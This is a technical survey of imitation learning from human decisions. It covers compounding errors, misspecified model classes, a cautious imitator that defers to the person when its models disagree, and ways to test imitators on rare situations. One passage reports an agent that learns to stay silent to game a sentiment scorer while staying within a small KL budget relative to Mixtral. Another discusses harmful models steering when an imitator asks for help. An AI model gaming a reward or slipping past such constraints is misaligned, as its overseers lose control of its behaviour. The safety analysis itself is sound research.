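Which measure is better depends on the consequences of a mistake. If one wrong query delays the whole batch, the Monday model delays 800 times as many batches as the no-warning model. If a mistake affects only one claim, the two models do about equally well, with the no-warning model making an average of 0.045 wrong decisions per batch and the Monday model 0.040. If the main danger is paying fraudulent claims, the model selected by log loss is better. The Hellinger distance weights each kind of sequence by how often it occurs, so a model that is wrong only in rare emergencies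 can still have a small distance.

The growth in this example also depends on the model learning nothing within a batch. If we replace the fixed probability of 0.1 with Laplace's rule, restarted at each warning batch, the no-warning model loses only ln(1,001), or 6.9 nats, on 1,000 queries in a row. Its average loss falls to 0.0003 nats per batch, and log loss selects it.

### Three attempts to stop the growth

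Rohatgi and colleagues first show that a record contains enough information to avoid the growth. They use the ρ-estimator, a method that Baraud and Birgé developed for statistics in general. It compares models in pairs, and for each recorded sequence it converts the ratio x of their probabilities into a score

τ(x) = ( √(1/x) − 1 ) / ( √(1/x) + 1 ),

which always lies between −1 and 1. It then picks the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. Over 20,000 batches, one warning batch counts about 1 point against the no-warning model, and the 4,000 Monday batches together count about 223 points against the Monday model. The ρ-estimator therefore selects the no-warning model.

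The method's approximation factor doesn't depend on the sequence length H, but the constant in the proof is 68, so the guarantee is most useful for long sequences. The method is hard to compute because it has to find each model's strongest rival. A computer can try every pair in a short list of models, but a million models make about 500 billion pairs.

Their next approach keeps log loss and repairs two of its weaknesses. The first is that the guarantee for plain log loss gets much weaker if one wants it to hold with high probability. To fix this, they fit a model to each of several separate parts of the record and let the ρ-estimator choose among the few winners. The other weakness concerns W, the largest ratio between the person's probability for a choice and a model's. The factor is of order H × ln W, and without a limit on W it can be arbitrarily large. They remove W by replacing each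 model's log loss with

−ln( (1 − λ) × model's probability + λ × person's probability ),

where λ is a very small number. The factor then grows roughly in proportion to H, apart from logarithms.

This smoothing requires the person's own probability for each recorded choice. Those probabilities are available when a small AI model copies a large one, but a log of human decisions contains only the choices themselves. For a person, one could instead give every option a minimum probability in every model. With two options and a minimum of one in 100 million, ln W is at most 18.4, and the minimum adds a stray act to only about one in 100,000 sequences of 1,000 choices.

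Rohatgi and colleagues prove that step-by-step fitting can't generally avoid multiplying the best model's squared distance by a factor proportional to H. Their theorem covers any method that must end with a member of the class and that sets the model's behaviour at each step from the person's probabilities up to that step and its own earlier decisions, even if it knows those probabilities exactly. But in the problem they construct, the best model's squared distance is 2^(−H), which is about 10^(−301) for sequences of 1,000 steps. Multiplying that by 1,000 still leaves a negligible error. They call finding a stronger example an interesting open question.

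They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can reduce the factor much below a power of H for every problem in a simple family of models, even if the algorithm may give an answer outside the family.

### What carries over to a mixture

These theorems concern methods that select a single model, but some of their conclusions also hold for a Bayesian mixture. In the realizable case, the loss bound limits the mixture's expected total KL divergence over all the recorded sequences to ln(1/w), where w is the true model's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted models and 10,000 sequences, the average is at most 0.0007 nats per sequence, however long the sequences are. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so its average is also at most 0.0007.

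The failure with the two models of the batches also carries over. After a million batches, the Monday model leads by about 70,000 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 16,000, so it has almost all the posterior weight. As in the duty officer's case, a smaller fixed learning rate wouldn't reverse that lead, but applying the β-divergence to whole batches would.

The growth with length also has an upper limit for a mixture. Rohatgi and colleagues use a known inequality between KL divergence and Hellinger distance. Over a whole sequence the ratio of probabilities can reach W^H, and combining the inequality with the loss bound gives

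mixture's average squared distance ≤ (2 + H ln W) × smallest squared distance in the class + ln(1/w)/n,

where n is the number of recorded sequences and w is now the prior weight of the model with the smallest distance. For the batches the first term is 0.23, while the Monday model's actual figure is 0.042.

The theorem about step-by-step methods doesn't directly apply to a Bayesian mixture, because the mixture's predictions needn't match those of any single model in the class. The theorem probably does apply if the class has separate models for each step, the prior treats the steps independently and the posterior settles on one model at every step, though this is an inference. There is no reason to expect it to apply when models tie.

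Both bounds for the mixture assume that it keeps updating its weights within each sequence, and an imitator has to do the same with its own choices. Suppose 99.9% of the posterior weight is on models that pay every claim and 0.1% on a model that queries every claim. If the weights stay fixed during a batch of 1,000 claims, the imitator has a 0.1% chance of querying each claim and a 63% chance of querying at least one. If it updates after each choice, the first payment rules out the querying model, so only 0.1% of batches contain a query. The weights should return to their earlier values when the batch ends, because the imitator's choices are not evidence about the officer.

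### Practising to find the costly mistakes

An imitator may be unable to do what the person does. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to. Such an imitator can't avoid every mistake, and they argue that it must interact with its surroundings to learn which mistakes are serious.

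This is consistent with the ρ-estimator avoiding compounding errors using only a record, because the ρ-estimator's guarantee is relative to the best model's distance from the person. If the officer settles every suspicious claim by phoning the garage and the imitator can't phone, every available model has a squared distance close to 2 on those files. The guarantee then can't be used to decide whether paying or querying would be the better substitute, and the record doesn't show the results of either.

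Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose an algorithm called GUITAR, which repeats two steps. First, it adjusts a scoring rule, chosen from a fixed set, to favour the person's recorded behaviour over the imitator's attempts so far. Then the imitator practises to improve its score. It starts practice runs in situations taken from recorded data, rather than always at the beginning of the task, and learns the last step first, so it doesn't have to search through every possible course of action.

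If each step earns up to one point, then with unlimited recorded data the imitator's average shortfall over its attempts is at most

H × e + H² × a + H × √( ln(number of scoring rules) / number of rounds ).

Here a is the error left by imperfect practice, and e is how far the best policy available to the imitator falls short of the best conceivable action, averaged over the person's situations, under the least favourable scoring rule and current policy. For example, with 100 steps, e = 0.05, a = 0.0001, 1,000 scoring rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 5 + 1 + 2.6 = 8.6 points out of 100.

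More practice reduces the last two terms but not the first, which grows in proportion to H only if e stays the same as the task gets longer. Since e can be as large as H, the bound may still grow with H². Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a proof that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, the number of trials or questions to the expert can grow as 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps.

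They also argue that practice should start from situations the imitator can reach. A humanoid robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball gains little from practice that starts with its hand at the rim, and would do better to learn a layup. So they add starting points from other data, such as the attempts of a less skilled robot with the same body.

In one test, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a goal in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. They compare GUITAR with two versions of behaviour cloning and two other methods, one that always practises from the start of the maze and one that practises from the expert's positions. In slides on the work, they report that starting from positions the robot can reach gave better results than starting from the expert's. They ran the experiment ten times. The test isolates one cause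 of misspecification in a setting where failed attempts do no harm.

To practise, an imitator of the claims officer would have to either make wrong decisions on real claims or use a simulator that accurately predicts how claimants and garages respond. Someone would also have to choose the set of scoring rules, and the guarantee covers only what those rules measure. A Bayesian mixture also couldn't learn from the practice by ordinary updating. Its models predict the officer's choices, not the outcomes of the imitator's choices, so their weights can change only when she shows what she would have done.

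## Deciding when the imitator should ask the person

An imitator that acts in a person's place learns more about her only if it sometimes asks her to choose, but it is useless if it always asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a rule under which the imitator acts alone only to the extent that its leading models agree, and otherwise asks the person. Their theorems cover tasks that never restart, such as driving when a crashed car can't be replaced. The earlier theorems they review all assume separate attempts.

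### Acting only where the leading models agree

The imitator goes through four steps at each choice:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The threshold α is a small number that the user sets.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person and carries out her choice.
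4. If it asked, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If it acted alone, the weights stay as they were.

After the claims officer's first four decisions, the steady model had a weight of 0.650, the coin-toss model 0.279 and the repeat model 0.071. With α at 0.1, the imitator keeps the first two and drops the repeat model, whose weight is less than a tenth of the total. The steady model gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 and "query" 0.1, while the coin-toss model gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it pays the next claim with probability 0.5 and queries it with probability 0.1. It asks the officer with the remaining probability of 0.4. If α were 0.5, the imitator would keep only the steady model and would never ask.

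In the paper's example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The class contains every combination of these probabilities, about 530,000 models, so one of them is exactly right. A client leaves once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times with α at 10^(−14). It asked the agent about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client ever left.

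### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that one model in the class describes the person exactly. Let w be that model's prior weight and θ the probability of asking at a given choice. The first theorem limits the questions:

expected sum of θ³ over all choices ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite even over an endless record, so θ must shrink towards zero, although the questions may never stop. The bound is very loose. For the travel agent it is about 2 × 10^50, while the imitator asked only 487 times. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could avoid the factor of 1/α³.

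According to the second theorem, the imitator never drops the exact model, with probability at least 1 − α/w. The user should therefore set α well below w. This requires an estimate of w, and the paper gives no general method for finding one.

As long as the imitator keeps the exact model, its own chance of taking an action can't exceed the person's, because it uses the lowest probability among the kept models. Asking adds θ times the person's probability. Together,

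imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × person's probability.

So the imitator never does anything the person would never do. The paper also uses this inequality to bound the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the imitator's choices. The total divergence after t choices grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per choice shrinks to zero. This result requires that the person and her surroundings respond to an action the same way whether she or the imitator chose it.

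The main theorem concerns events that the person would rarely cause. Unlike the earlier work, it places no upper limit on how harmful such an event may be. As the person's chance of causing an event shrinks, the imitator's chance must eventually shrink too, but very slowly. With two actions, w = 1/1,000, α = 1/100,000 and 1,000 choices, the bound guarantees nothing about an event unless the person's chance of causing it is below about e^(−360,000,000). The bound is this weak partly because the imitator may ask far more often than usual in the histories that make up the event. The exact model may also drop out at some point, with probability at most α/w (1% here), and then the bound no longer applies.

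A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the paper, constructs a case where even a good rule needs many questions. It has 1,000 equally weighted deterministic models, one of them right, and 1,000 decisions. On each decision, a different model disagrees with all the others. The lone model is right on only one of these decisions, but following the majority on that one would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the mixture's extra log loss grows only with ln(1/w).

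Cohen replies that this case is unrealistic because many wrong models will usually make the same mistake at the same time, so a single answer removes them all. Another commenter uses this idea to sketch a rule for choosing between two actions. It assumes that the dangerous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the right model has at least δ. The imitator takes an action if the surviving models that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the alternative. Otherwise it asks. The early questions each remove about half the remaining weight, and each later one removes at least one model, so the imitator needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε at 0.001 and δ at one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a million. But this rule also relies on the right model being in the class. Without it, the person's choices could eventually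 rule out every model.

### Where the proofs need the right model

If the person is outside the class, w is zero, so no positive α is below it. The proofs don't hold in general if the KL-closest model replaces the exact one.

The proof that the exact model stays in the kept set follows 1/v, where v is that model's current weight. When the imitator asks, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/v by the mixture's probability for the answer and divides it by the model's own. With p for the person's probabilities, M for the mixture's and m for the model's, the average factor is

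sum over choices of p(choice) × M(choice) / m(choice).

If m equals p, the two cancel and the sum is at most 1. Then 1/v doesn't grow on average, so by a standard theorem the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If m is only the closest model to p, the two don't cancel and the sum can exceed 1.

The sum is still at most 1 if the closest model meets the central condition described earlier, at a learning rate of 1, on the choices the imitator asks about. With tempered weights, the same steps work at any rate that meets the condition. A suitable learning rate could therefore keep the closest model in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now that model's prior weight. The paper doesn't make this extension, which would apply only to the second theorem.

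The limit on the number of questions has a different proof. Cohen and colleagues show that the blended prediction of the top few models approaches the person's true probabilities. Each kept model has at least a share α of such a blend, so its own predictions must approach those probabilities too, and the kept models end up agreeing. When no model is correct, they may disagree forever or agree on wrong probabilities.

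The remaining theorems depend on the inequality with 1 + θ, which needs the exact model. A weaker version survives without it. For every kept model m,

imitator's probability of an action ≤ m(action) + θ × person's probability.

So if just one kept model gives a harmful act a low probability, the imitator will rarely choose that act on its own, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, and that a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They conjecture that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either. The weaker inequality supports this as long as the imitator keeps that approximation. But the conjecture doesn't specify what "best" means. If it means KL-closest, the best model in the duty officer's case is A,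 which deals with 99% of alarms without telling a manager, so a guarantee to do about as well as A would be worthless.

### Questions about alarms

The officer escalates 95% of alarms and 1% of routine calls. Model A gives escalation a 1.1% probability on every call, while model B gives it 95% on alarms and 2.5% on routine calls. The imitator starts with equal weights on the two models and keeps both.

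On an alarm, the lowest probabilities are 1.1% for escalating and 5% for not escalating, so the imitator asks the person the remaining 94% of the time. On a routine call, they are 1.1% and 97.5%, so it asks 1.4% of the time. About 90% of alarms then reach a manager, and the imitator asks about 1,500 questions per 100,000 calls.

The questions also change which model the evidence favours, because only the answers update the weights. Per 100,000 calls with both models kept, the averages are:

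| | Every call recorded | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16 |
| Evidence for B from alarms (nats) | 409 | 384 |
| Evidence for A from routine calls (nats) | 590 | 8 |
| Model ahead at the end | A, by 181 | B, by 376 |

The models make nearly the same predictions about routine calls, so the imitator seldom asks about them, and A's small advantage on each one never accumulates. With α at 0.000001, A drops out once it is 13.8 nats behind, which takes about four escalated alarms, or roughly 4,300 calls. The imitator then follows B alone and stops asking. It handles alarms as the officer does, but also makes about 1,500 unnecessary escalations per 100,000 calls.

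This good result depends on the answers being an unrepresentative sample. A statistician might correct for that by weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking for it, but this would restore the original frequencies and put A back in the lead.

A long recorded log can spoil the result before the imitator asks anything. After 100,000 recorded calls, A is 181 nats ahead on average, so B has already dropped out. With only one model left, the imitator finds no disagreement, so it never asks, its weights never change, and it ignores nearly every alarm forever. Even after 10,000 recorded calls, B has dropped out in about 60% of records. To keep B in half of the records with 100,000 calls, α would have to be around 10^(−79).

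Cohen and colleagues recommend something close to such a log. They suggest starting with consecutive questions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, so that the imitator asks fewer questions later. This usually raises the right model's weight if that model is in the class, but in the duty officer's case it removes the model that is right about alarms.

A lower learning rate for the log would help here. B would still trail A, but it only has to stay within 13.8 nats. With a rate of 0.01, A's lead after 100,000 recorded calls is 1.8 nats, so the imitator keeps both models and starts asking about alarms. Full-strength updates on the answers would then move the weight to B. That this combination would work is an inference from the arithmetic, and the combination fails if the log is long enough.

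No value of α helps if every model makes the same predictions for alarms as for other calls. Suppose the class contains only two models, which predict escalation rates of 1.1% and 2.5% on all calls. The imitator then asks the person on 1.4% of alarms, the same rate as for routine calls, and about 98% of alarms never reach a manager. The imitator can't distinguish agreement among wrong models from agreement among accurate ones. An absolute test of fit could still trigger questions here.

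### When no model stays best

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, raised a related problem in an online exchange with Cohen. No realistic model of a person gets everything right, so different models will be accurate about different things. In his example, one model captures Sally's opinions about flowers and another captures her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the flower model loses weight and may be dropped. The remaining models could then all predict well for a while and later make the same harmful prediction. If the right model is in the class, its weight is unlikely ever to fall far behind the others. Without it, the models' relative weights can swing back and forth without limit, so no fixed threshold is certain to keep a good model.

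Cohen replied that real records are finite, so some model is best at the end. That model can't have fallen too far behind earlier, or it wouldn't have recovered, so a small enough α would have kept it throughout. He granted that the lead could keep changing forever in an endless record with a fixed list of models, but he doubted that this describes an intelligent system, which could generate a new model that combines the flower and butter models.

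The officer who decides by tossing a fair coin tests both replies. The two models give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and α is 0.000001. While the imitator keeps both models, it chooses heads a third of the time, chooses tails a third of the time, and otherwise asks, so its actions match the coin perfectly. But each answer doubles the odds for one model or the other. After 400 questions on average, one model is ahead by a factor of more than a million, and the imitator drops the other. It then never asks again and chooses heads either a third or two thirds of the time.

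Lowering α to 10^(−12) raises the average to 1,600 questions. So Cohen's first reply works for a record of known length, but the imitator has to keep asking on a third of all flips. His second reply works better, because adding a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 solves the problem. Similarly, a model that followed A on routine calls and B on alarms would predict the duty officer almost perfectly. But a system can only combine the models it has, and combining two models that both fail to account for alarms won't help it predict what the officer does during one.

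Demski worried most that harmful models could influence when the imitator asks questions, and might use the timing to affect the outside world. Cohen replied that a model can do this only once, because the wrong prediction that triggers the question also removes the model.

Demski and Cohen also discussed whether a person can answer well at short notice. A self-driving car might hand over control while the driver is sipping a drink, and it would then learn what a distracted driver does. Cohen suggested that the car check whether it is likely to ask for help in the next few steps and, if so, alert the driver in time. This would cause some false alarms.

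### An optimiser held close to the imitator

Developers often start with an imitator. They train a chatbot such as ChatGPT first to predict human text and then to earn a high score, for example from raters, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The penalty is a KL divergence averaged over the trained system's own choices, so it is infinite if the system might do something that has zero probability under the predictor. If the predictor were an exact copy of a careful person, any finite limit on the penalty would rule out everything she never does.

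In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection is weak when the predictor is a Bayesian mixture over all programs. The weakness comes from the programs described earlier, which copy the person until some new event and then follow another plan. If such an exception takes Δ extra bits to describe, the total penalty for following the other plan is at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long it continues.

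For the ten-bit exception "hang up on bomb threats", that is less than 7 nats. An imitator that samples from the mixture would rarely start hanging up, but an optimiser that scores better by hanging up can do it every time and use less than 7 nats in total. Most of that total comes from the first few hang-ups, because after them the mixture itself gives further ones a high probability. According to the paper, plans with a nearly perfect score can also be short to describe, since "find whatever scores highest" is a short instruction.

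Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. A separate program scored the agent by how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum score. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, and later ones added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably.

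A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the silences were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Another language model compared transcripts and chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

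The experiment used only a few training runs, and Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture. Cohen and colleagues also note that scoring well wasn't what made silence simple, so the results don't test that part of the theory. The results do show that an optimiser can push a predictor of people into a simple pattern that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the original predictor.

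The proposed remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as this imitator keeps the exact model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The penalty against the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty against the person, so any limit on the first also holds for the second. Sometimes no action keeps the penalty within the limit, and the system then has to ask the person for help.

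Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of the person. With a limit of 1%, an optimiser could give almost 1% probability to an act she never performs, while any limit on KL divergence would rule that act out.

The remedy still assumes that the right model is in the class. In the duty officer's case, suppose a system earns points for bothering managers less. If the imitator has kept only model A, the penalty for leaving an alarm unanswered is 0.011 nats, so the penalty for ignoring 100 alarms in a row is 1.1 nats. The penalty would be 300 nats if it were measured against the officer herself, or if the imitator had kept model B as well.

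A rough version of this, which doesn't require running the full mixture, would be to train several neural networks and ask the person whenever they disagree. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggest starting the networks from different random settings, but one objects that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues call finding a faithful approximation that is practical to compute an open problem. They are reluctant to endorse such a group of networks where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

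### When the imitator's actions shape its evidence

The cautious imitator never counts its own choices as evidence about the person. Suppose an imitator of the claims officer did count its choices as hers, using Laplace's rule and starting with no record. Its share of payments would settle at a random value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it started from a record of 19 payments in 20 claims, the share would settle around 0.91, give or take 0.06, and acting for longer wouldn't bring it any closer to her true rate.

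Even if an imitator learns only from the person's choices, its actions can affect which situations she faces. Economists have studied this kind of feedback in learners whose models are all wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, consider a learner that draws one model from its posterior, takes the best action under that model, and updates on the resulting payoff. They prove that there are three main patterns when the learner has two models that recommend different actions. If each model fits better under its own recommended action, the posterior settles on one of them at random. If the same model fits better under both actions, the posterior always settles on that model. If each model fits worse under its own action, the posterior never settles.

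In one of their examples, a firm chooses between a high and a low price and underestimates how strongly customers react to prices. At the high price, it sells less than either of its models predicts, which favours the model that recommends the low price. When it switches to the low price, it sells more than either model predicts, which favours the model that recommends the high price. If true demand is in a middle range, the firm keeps switching between the two prices forever, even though its customers never change.

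The duty officer's calls could follow the same patterns. Suppose an imitator draws A or B from its posterior each day and follows it, while the officer handles a random sample of calls from which it learns. A fits better when alarms make up less than about one call in 690, and B fits better when they are more common. The outcome then depends on how callers react when nobody deals with an alarm:

| How callers react | Alarms while A acts | Alarms while B acts | Long-run result |
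|---|---|---|---|
| They ring again | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | Keeps switching |
| They give up | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Settles on A or B by chance |
| No change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Settles on A |

In the second row, ignoring alarms makes them rarer, and their rarity is then evidence for the model that ignores them. Dai and colleagues study a learner that observes payoffs, not a person's choices, so their patterns apply here only by analogy. They also expect that as the number of models grows, endless switching becomes less common and the posterior more often settles on one model or a small group.

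The imitator would break the loop in all three rows by asking whenever the models disagree. At least one in 16 of the calls the officer answers would then be alarms, however the callers react, so the evidence would favour B for as long as the imitator kept both models.

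## Testing an imitator of people on rare choices

An imitator of the duty officer that has kept only model A never queries the officer about alarms, so someone has to find its mistake before it acts alone. The average match rate won't reveal the mistake. If the imitator always takes the more probable action, it matches the officer on 98.9% of calls, while even a perfect model of her would match only 99.0%, because her decisions vary. In a test on 10,000 random calls, chance moves the match rate by about 0.1 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two.

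### Choosing and collecting the situations

The alternative is to test each important situation separately. Somebody who knows the officer's work lists the situations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as alarms, bomb threats and calls from children. They then collect examples of each, keep those examples out of the data used for fitting, and compare the officer's decisions with the imitator's.

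Self-driving car researchers already collect unusual scenes deliberately. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of such scenes, an AI model rated clips from driving logs. Routine driving scores 1 or 2 out of 10, and extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision score 9 or 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual made the car brake or otherwise change its behaviour. This rule would leave out a scene where the driver should have braked and didn't.

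*CoIRL-AD* (2025), a paper on a driving system, builds its "long-tail" test sets from the errors of two systems. One set has 2,247 scenes in which either system planned a path too far from the recorded one. The other has 124 scenes in which either system's plan led to a collision. Such sets are useful for comparing systems on hard scenes, but they can't give a failure rate for dangerous scenes, because they leave out the dangerous scenes that both systems handled well. The same limit applies to the scenes that *SPHINX* (2026) recommends for retraining, which target a driving program's known weaknesses.

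### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the failure is hanging up on an alarm, which the officer never does. If the imitator hangs up on a share q of alarms, its chance of getting through n independent alarms without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With no failures in 300 alarms, the bound is just under 1%. At one alarm in 1,000 calls, collecting 300 alarms takes about 300,000 recorded calls.

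| Upper bound on the failure rate | Alarms needed, with no failures | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of alarms needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. A good imitator can also fail by bad luck. If it hangs up on one alarm in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300 alarms.

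Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautiously using such a bound in place of a best estimate may lead to worse decisions later. Suppose one imitator has hung up on none of 300 alarms, and long experience shows that another hangs up on 0.6%. Someone who treats the 1% bound as the first imitator's failure rate will choose the second. But with a uniform prior, the first one's expected failure rate is 1/302, or 0.33%. Priors meant to be neutral can also give different estimates, as the paper points out. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.17% here. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that uses all the available information, which might include the record of similar imitators.

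The calculation also assumes that the alarms are independent. If the 300 alarms come from 30 fires with ten calls each, and the imitator treats every call about the same fire alike, the test has only 30 independent examples and the bound is 9.5%. Testing many kinds of situation also gives an imitator more chances to pass by luck. To be 95% confident that 20 such bounds of 1% all hold, a tester needs about 600 examples of each kind.

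Staged alarms are quicker to collect, but the bound then applies only to staged alarms, and the officer may act differently if she recognises a drill. If the imitator chooses at random from its probabilities, the tester can save time by reading them. An imitator that gives hanging up a 0.5% chance on every alarm has a 22% chance of getting through 300 alarms without hanging up, but a tester who reads its probabilities can see the problem on the first alarm.

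Very large errors take far fewer examples to detect. Model A would probably escalate none of the first ten alarms, while the officer would escalate nine or ten.

### Allowing for the person's own inconsistency

The officer herself holds back 5% of alarms, so the tester has to compare her escalation rate with the imitator's rather than use a test that allows no failures. With 300 alarms, each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the true rate is 95%, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

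If her exceptions are random, even an imitator that drew its decisions from her exact probabilities would match her on individual alarms only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). She would agree with herself at the same rate if she judged the same alarms twice, independently. The tester can measure her consistency by showing her some of the alarms again a few weeks later.

These tests compare single decisions, so they miss errors that compound when the imitator acts many times. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a report on a program that drives in a simulator, describes a low loss on held-out data as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of driving ability. The tester should therefore also run the imitator through whole sequences of calls in a simulation.

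### What existing imitators can tell us

Researchers have tested imitators in driving, psychology experiments and surveys, but no published test seems to split an imitator's errors by how often people face each situation. The imitators are neural networks rather than Bayesian mixtures, and most are language models either trained on people's choices or just told to answer as a certain person.

The comparison is most useful for networks trained on people's choices with log loss, because this training also favours the KL-closest model, given enough data and a successful search. We can check whether these networks make the three errors derived for a misspecified class: carrying common habits over to rare cases, averaging distinct behaviours, and giving probability to acts the person never performs. We can't learn from the networks how a posterior would change. Even if a network makes one of these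 errors, the cause may be limited data or the training method rather than misspecification.

### Driving in dangerous scenes

*CurricuVLM* (2025), a paper on training self-driving cars, does separate dangerous scenes from regular ones. Its behaviour-cloned driver, trained on 28,000 successful expert runs, completed 58.6% of the road in regular test scenes and 53.2% in safety-critical ones.

The drop is weak evidence that the driver carried over habits from regular scenes. Dangerous scenes are harder for any driver, and this one already did badly on regular scenes. Too few dangerous examples or compounding errors could also explain the drop. The result may not apply to imitators of people, since the expert in such experiments can be a program. A stronger test would record what human drivers do in each kind of dangerous scene and compare the imitator with them.

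### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 to minimize log loss on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back. Its average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

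They also let Centaur act on its own. In one task that distinguishes two ways of learning from rewards, some runs used one, some used the other and some mixed them, as people do. So Centaur didn't average the two behaviours into one in this task.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in a task where a participant chooses repeatedly between two options, which pay out 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 trials, the two rates swap without warning, and people usually change their choice within several trials. A model that mostly repeats the last choice predicts well except when the person switches. Suppose somebody switches once in 100 trials, and a model gives repetition a 99% chance on each trial. The model's average log loss is only about 0.06 nats per trial, although it gave the switch a probability of 1%.

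In this task, Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices, which came from a simple learning program rather than from people. When acting alone, however, Centaur adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched, while Llama switched more convincingly. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, Centaur was much more likely than people to keep using an old rule after the rule had changed.

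Both failures look like a common habit carried over to a rare case. But Centaur's repeated choices also become part of its input, so compounding errors could explain the failures too. The card-sorting failure might also come from a lack of training on similar tasks. One could test the habit explanation by scoring only the first few choices after each change, with the person's real history as the input.

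Another criticism is that Centaur relies on patterns in past choices and makes little use of the task instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks with missing or misleading instructions. One misleading instruction should have made it always choose the letter J. The Brighter Side of News reports in *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* that Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks.

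In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader check on smaller models trained on Centaur's data. They hid what participants had seen and the feedback they got, but kept the past choices. Across 27 experiments, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone couldn't account for the models' accuracy.

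Oh and Gobet found that training on the full dataset instead of half of it lowered their largest model's loss by only 0.008 nats per choice, so more participants in the same experiments would add little. The eight models they compared most closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 nats on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 new ones. The larger losses on new experiments probably reflect the limited range of tasks in training rather than the amount of data.

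They suggest that the familiar scores may be close to a limit set by people's own randomness, though the training method may also miss some patterns. Even if the scores are close to that limit, it is an average, so a model could come close to it and still miss most of the switches.

### Survey answers and lost minorities

In surveys, the main question is whether language models understate how much people's answers vary. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the percentage of people who gave each answer in 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. A model scores 0 if it does as well as assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 if its predictions match perfectly. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

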